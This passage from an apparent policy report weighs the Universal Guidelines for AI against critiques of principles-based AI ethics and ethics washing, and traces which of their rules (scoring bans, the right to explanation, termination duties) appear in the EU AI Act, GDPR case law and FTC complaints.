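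Clinicians seldom reason directly from high-level principles, because ethics committees, institutional policies and past cases have already turned the principles into more specific guidance. AI developers have no proven way to do the same. Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements later derived from it, because each step towards a specific rule involves a new moral choice that needs its own defence.

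**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise, but a member expelled from IEEE or ACM can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

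The consensus on AI principles hides deep disagreement. Principles rely on concepts such as fairness and dignity, which philosophers call essentially contested because people can sincerely and reasonably understand them in conflicting ways. For example, a lender might find that applicants from one district default more often than those from another. It could apply the same cut-off to everyone and reject more people from the first district, or adjust the cut-offs so that it approves the same share of applicants from each. Supporters of both policies could sign a principle of fairness in good faith, and would not discover their disagreement until someone had to set the cut-off.

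### Do the four gaps apply to the Universal Guidelines?

The lack of a common aim is less of a problem for the Guidelines than for most of the 84 documents. The Guidelines give rights to individuals and duties to institutions, which makes sense because their interests may conflict. A bank can tell a borrower why it refused her a loan without caring about her. But the Guidelines impose nothing like a doctor's duty to the patient, so a bank could probably comply with all twelve rules and still steer a borrower towards its most expensive loan.

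The missing professional norms also matter less for the Guidelines, because their duties fall on institutions and not on individual developers. Mittelstadt recommends such a shift from professional ethics to organisational ethics, and complains that most initiatives never question whether a particular application is legitimate. The Guidelines' assessment obligation does raise that question. Decades of experience with fair information practices can also help with secret files, transparency and data quality, but are of little use in deciding when an institution has lost control of a machine.

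Some of the Guidelines are easier to put into practice than others. "Unfair bias", "impermissible" discrimination and "adequate evaluation" are the kind of phrases Mittelstadt criticizes, and the lender with two districts could not use them to decide what to do. The identification obligation and the ban on unitary scoring need far less interpretation. For example, a regulator could check whether a company had identified itself as responsible for a system without first deciding what justice requires.

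The accountability gap applies fully to the Guidelines. Because they are soft law, nobody can lose a licence and no company can be made to pay damages for violating them. The Public Voice states that primary responsibility lies with the institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" AI systems, which usefully includes investors and other funders, but it provides no way to hold them to that responsibility.

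### What can be said for principles

The comparison with medicine can also support a more hopeful view. Mittelstadt himself describes the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, as narrowly concerned with professional conduct and paternalistic towards patients. The US National Research Act, which responded to abuses in human research, came 127 years later. Medical ethics did not start with the supports it has now, so AI may still acquire the ones it lacked in 2019. Early principles might help by giving critics a standard to cite when something goes wrong. This defence is limited because doctors in 1847 already had patients and a recognisable profession, and because 127 years is a long time to wait for effective rules.

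Mittelstadt accepts that statements of principle can focus public debate, and that broad concepts can, at best, let people work out requirements that suit a particular setting. A hospital and a car maker probably should have different safety rules. Broad principles become a problem when a company treats signing them as proof that it has done the detailed work.

Mittelstadt's most important qualification is that "a principled approach could be deemed successful" if a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users and data subjects emerged from AI ethics. The Public Voice could accept nearly all of his argument on those terms, because from the start it wanted governments to turn the Guidelines into law. In 2019, however, Mittelstadt thought AI development was unlikely to get stronger legal and professional accountability in the near term.

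## Whether principles bind anyone: ethics washing and the Guidelines' record in law

A principle can be enforceable in three senses. Its wording may be precise enough for an outsider to identify a breach, a legislature may have made it law, or an authority may investigate and penalise breaches. A ban on secret files can be clear but have no legal force, and a statute can go unenforced because the regulator has no staff.

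Some of the Universal Guidelines, such as the scoring ban, are worded precisely enough to enforce. The Public Voice asks governments to adopt the rules as law, but provides no regulator, complaints procedure or penalty, which is the accountability gap that Mittelstadt found in AI ethics generally. EPIC sought some means of enforcement through its request to the US National Science Foundation, since a funder can withhold money from projects that break its conditions. There is no sign that the foundation took up the idea.

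### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments to look responsible or to avoid regulation. Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments were presenting ethics as an easy alternative to law. One example is a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government.

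Wagner also criticises the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already binding, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not just call for its implementation. Rewriting a right as an ethical guideline can weaken it, because a guideline gives no legal recourse to people whose rights a company violates. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not specify what would trigger it. Wagner concludes that companies would probably have to violate these "potential" rights often and publicly before the Commission acted.

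The best-documented accusation concerns the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group asked two of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. The final text of April 2019 refers to "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the group's 52 seats, while only four members were experts in ethics.

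Metzinger's explanation is that companies prolong ethical debate to delay or prevent legislation. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment and agreed that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time". Both were on the losing side of the argument, and the lobbyist whom another member blamed for the deletion declined to comment. The timing is stronger evidence. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of legislation because it feared the ethics guidelines would not be ready. Whether or not anyone intended this, industry gained several months without progress towards binding rules.

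The group later revived at least one of the red lines. A defence of the guidelines from inside the group, published by DataEthics, promised that "critical concerns" would remain part of the group's work. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. Industry had delayed this red line by less than three months, although the recommendations were no more binding than the guidelines.

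Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is increasing but objects that its critics have begun to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy. Legislators who want to ban some scores and allow others need moral arguments for the distinction, and dismissing all ethics as corporate cover would deprive them of those arguments.

Wagner offers six minimum criteria for taking a set of commitments seriously:

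- early and regular participation by everyone with a stake
- independent outside oversight
- transparent decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for rights
- a clear account of how the commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict

The Universal Guidelines do best on the fifth, because a civil society coalition wrote them to obtain legislation. They fail the second entirely. On the last, The Public Voice lists related privacy laws in the memorandum but does not explain what an institution should do if a law and a guideline conflict. These weaknesses do not amount to ethics washing, since the coalition had no AI business to protect from regulation.

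### Google's pledge and the Dumfries House Principles

Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons or certain surveillance technology was clear enough for outsiders to check, at least on weapons. It also seems to have affected the company's conduct. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google would probably have kept bidding if it had only wanted to look responsible.

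On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a new version, without the list of applications it would not pursue or the specific promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. The new text still mentions human rights and international law.

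This strongly suggests that a pledge lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Google kept the text of its 2018 pledge for almost seven years, so dropping it is only weak evidence that the pledge was insincere. A US regulator can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but a company can generally still announce a different policy for the future.

The more recent Dumfries House Principles promise less. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants and states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The text came out of confidential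 discussions, so it does poorly on Wagner's criterion of transparent decisions.

Some of the principles that King Charles III and tech leaders unveiled are as vague as any from 2018. One example is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (Associated Press, 2026). Another is more precise. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. This is narrower than the Guidelines' right to human determination and would not help someone refused a loan, but it specifies which decisions it covers. Faisal also reports that the principles have no enforcement mechanism and no list of signatories. Without that list, critics cannot show that any particular company promised to follow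 the principles, which makes them weaker in this respect than Google's old pledge.

Whether this is ethics washing depends on what the companies do about legislation. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis praising the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. A person can hold that view and still support strict laws. But Wagner's charge will apply if a company later cites the principles as a reason to postpone a law.

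### Can soft law prepare hard law?

Defenders of non-binding principles reply that legislators usually draw on earlier texts. Soft law can supply definitions, test whether governments agree and make a prohibition seem normal before it comes to a vote. The EU AI Act of 2024 is good evidence for this. Its preamble refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines and summarises their seven requirements, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The Act also bases its rules on a system's level of risk, an approach the group's June 2019 recommendations favoured, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

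In 2020 two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its White Paper on AI. The Act's first prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, almost six years after the ethics guidelines appeared. Metzinger was right that the EU would spend years without binding rules, though he was mistaken if he expected nothing to come of the guidelines.

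None of this shows that the Universal Guidelines contributed to any law. The best way to find out whether they did is to trace individual rules, starting with the one that seems to be the clearest success.

### Unitary scoring

In November 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation covers companies as well as governments, so it is broader than the Guidelines' ban on scoring by national governments. However, it is not legally binding and does not define social scoring precisely. China adopted it while continuing to develop its social credit system.

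Article 5 of the EU AI Act is binding. It prohibits AI systems that evaluate people over time on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A city that used records of unpaid parking fines to deny families a nursery place would probably break this rule. The highest fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

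The Act is broader than the Guidelines because it covers companies and local authorities. The Commission's 2021 proposal was closer to the Guidelines, applying only to public authorities and those acting for them, but the final version extended the ban to the private sector. Unlike The Public Voice, EU legislators evidently did not want to rely on competition to restrain private scores.

In other respects the Act is narrower, because its ban on scoring applies only when an AI system is used and harmful treatment results. A ministry that gave every resident a general score without yet using it against anyone would violate the Guidelines but might not violate the Act. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security and lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined, so the institutions that most worried The Public Voice may face the weakest penalties.

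### Transparency and human determination

Both of the Guidelines' rights had precedents in law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had applied since May 2018, and an earlier version of the article dates from 1995. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

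A woman whose bank automatically refuses her credit can therefore demand a human review without proving that the system failed. The memorandum offers her less when a prior human decision is impractical, because it provides for review only after a failure. The Guidelines' plain wording is still broader than Article 22, because it has no exceptions and covers decisions that are only partly automated. A bank can try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation, although a purely formal approval should not be enough.

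The EU Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation on 27 February 2025 in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

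The judgment interprets Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, and does not visibly draw on the Guidelines. It also gives people more than the Guidelines do, because the court required an explanation that the customer could understand, while the memorandum requires only that an explanation be possible.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most kinds of system the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies even if a human made the final decision. It applies only if the decision has a significant adverse effect and no other EU law already provides the same right.

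The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The postponed chapter does not include Article 86 but does include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a borrower who invokes the article before the new date may face a dispute about whether it has any practical effect yet.

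### Termination

CAIDP asked the EU to include in the AI Act a duty to terminate systems that are no longer under human control. The Act contains no such rule, and no other binding law appears to contain the duty as the Guidelines state it. The nearest provisions divide that duty into smaller parts.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system it uses presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. These rules would cover the software that no longer responds to an electricity company's engineers if it is a safety component of the grid.

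For high-risk systems, these rules improve on the termination obligation. The duty to suspend arises when the company sees a risk, which may be well before it loses control. The company also has to tell someone, and the requirement of a safe state takes some account of the danger of an abrupt shutdown. But suspension can be temporary, the rules do not cover every AI system, and the EU has postponed them. A stop button is also of little use if the system can bypass it, which is the situation the termination obligation is meant for.

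Other laws go less far. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but not to shut the model down. In 2024 the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to them.

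The closest match is in the OECD's AI principles, which are also soft law. The OECD revised them in 2024 to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This calls for the ability to stop a system, whereas the Guidelines impose a duty to stop it.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

EPIC and CAIDP also tried to use the Guidelines under existing US law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. EPIC filed a complaint in November 2019 about HireVue, which used AI to assess job applicants from video interviews, and another in February 2020 about Airbnb's secret ratings of customers' trustworthiness. In March 2023 CAIDP filed a complaint about OpenAI, asking the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of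 GPT-4.

The complaints cited the Guidelines and the OECD principles in support, but their legal basis was US consumer law. The FTC could not have ruled against a company just for breaking the Guidelines. Under the statute, it may consider "established public policies" as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for its finding. The FTC has traditionally looked for such policies in formal sources like statutes and court decisions, so a text by a civil society coalition would carry little weight.

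The FTC took no known public action on either of EPIC's complaints. In January 2021, after wide public criticism, including from EPIC, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said the visual analysis added little to its predictions, so EPIC's complaint about the company may have led to the change, but this is unproven.

Events after the OpenAI complaint were more promising. In July 2023 newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, and that September CAIDP sent the US Senate a statement about its complaint. The FTC's questions concerned false statements about people and the security of users' data, among other things. But the FTC could have had its own reasons to investigate the world's best-known AI product, and no public enforcement order is known to have followed. By comparison, the day after CAIDP filed its complaint, Italy's data protection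 authority announced a temporary block under the GDPR on ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks. The Italian authority had a binding law and the power to issue an urgent order, so it did not need the Guidelines.

### Resemblance and influence

A later law may resemble the Guidelines because its drafters read them, because both drew on older privacy law, or because both responded to the same events. News about China's social credit system, for example, could have prompted several groups to propose a scoring ban independently. Good evidence of influence would be a later text that cites the Guidelines or copies their unusual wording, or an official who confirms having used them. The AI Act provides such evidence for the expert group's guidelines, which it refers to by name, but it never mentions the Universal Guidelines.

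The OECD is perhaps the most plausible place to look for the Guidelines' influence. At a meeting of senior officials in Paris in November 2018, Rotenberg urged OECD member countries to endorse the Guidelines, according to EPIC. The OECD adopted its own principles six months later, and CAIDP has continued to submit comments to it. But this shows only that the Guidelines' promoters had access to the OECD. The 2019 principles cover some of the same broad subjects as the Guidelines but do not include their scoring ban or termination obligation. Ordinary safety engineering could explain the 2024 addition on decommissioning.

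Most other claims of impact come from the Guidelines' promoters. Hickok and colleagues, all from CAIDP, write that their organisation's proposal for an international panel on AI informed a UN advisory report. Even if it did, that is evidence of CAIDP's influence, not the Guidelines', because the Guidelines do not mention such a panel.

Independent writers mention the Guidelines only briefly. Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) gives them a short paragraph that relies on CAIDP for its list of countries. It describes experts from 20 countries and territories, including Fiji, as "in attendance" in Brussels. Okolo and Raji probably mistook online signatories for participants. In October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted to AI and human rights. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights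 law* lists the resolution's sources, which include UNESCO's Recommendation but not the Guidelines.

Some accounts also credit the Guidelines with rules they do not contain. A 2024 book chapter written from CAIDP's side attributes a ban on mass surveillance to them. The twelve rules forbid secret profiling, but a government could openly film every street without breaking that rule. UNESCO's Recommendation does reject mass surveillance, in the same sentence as social scoring, so the error makes the Guidelines' influence on the Recommendation look greater than it was.
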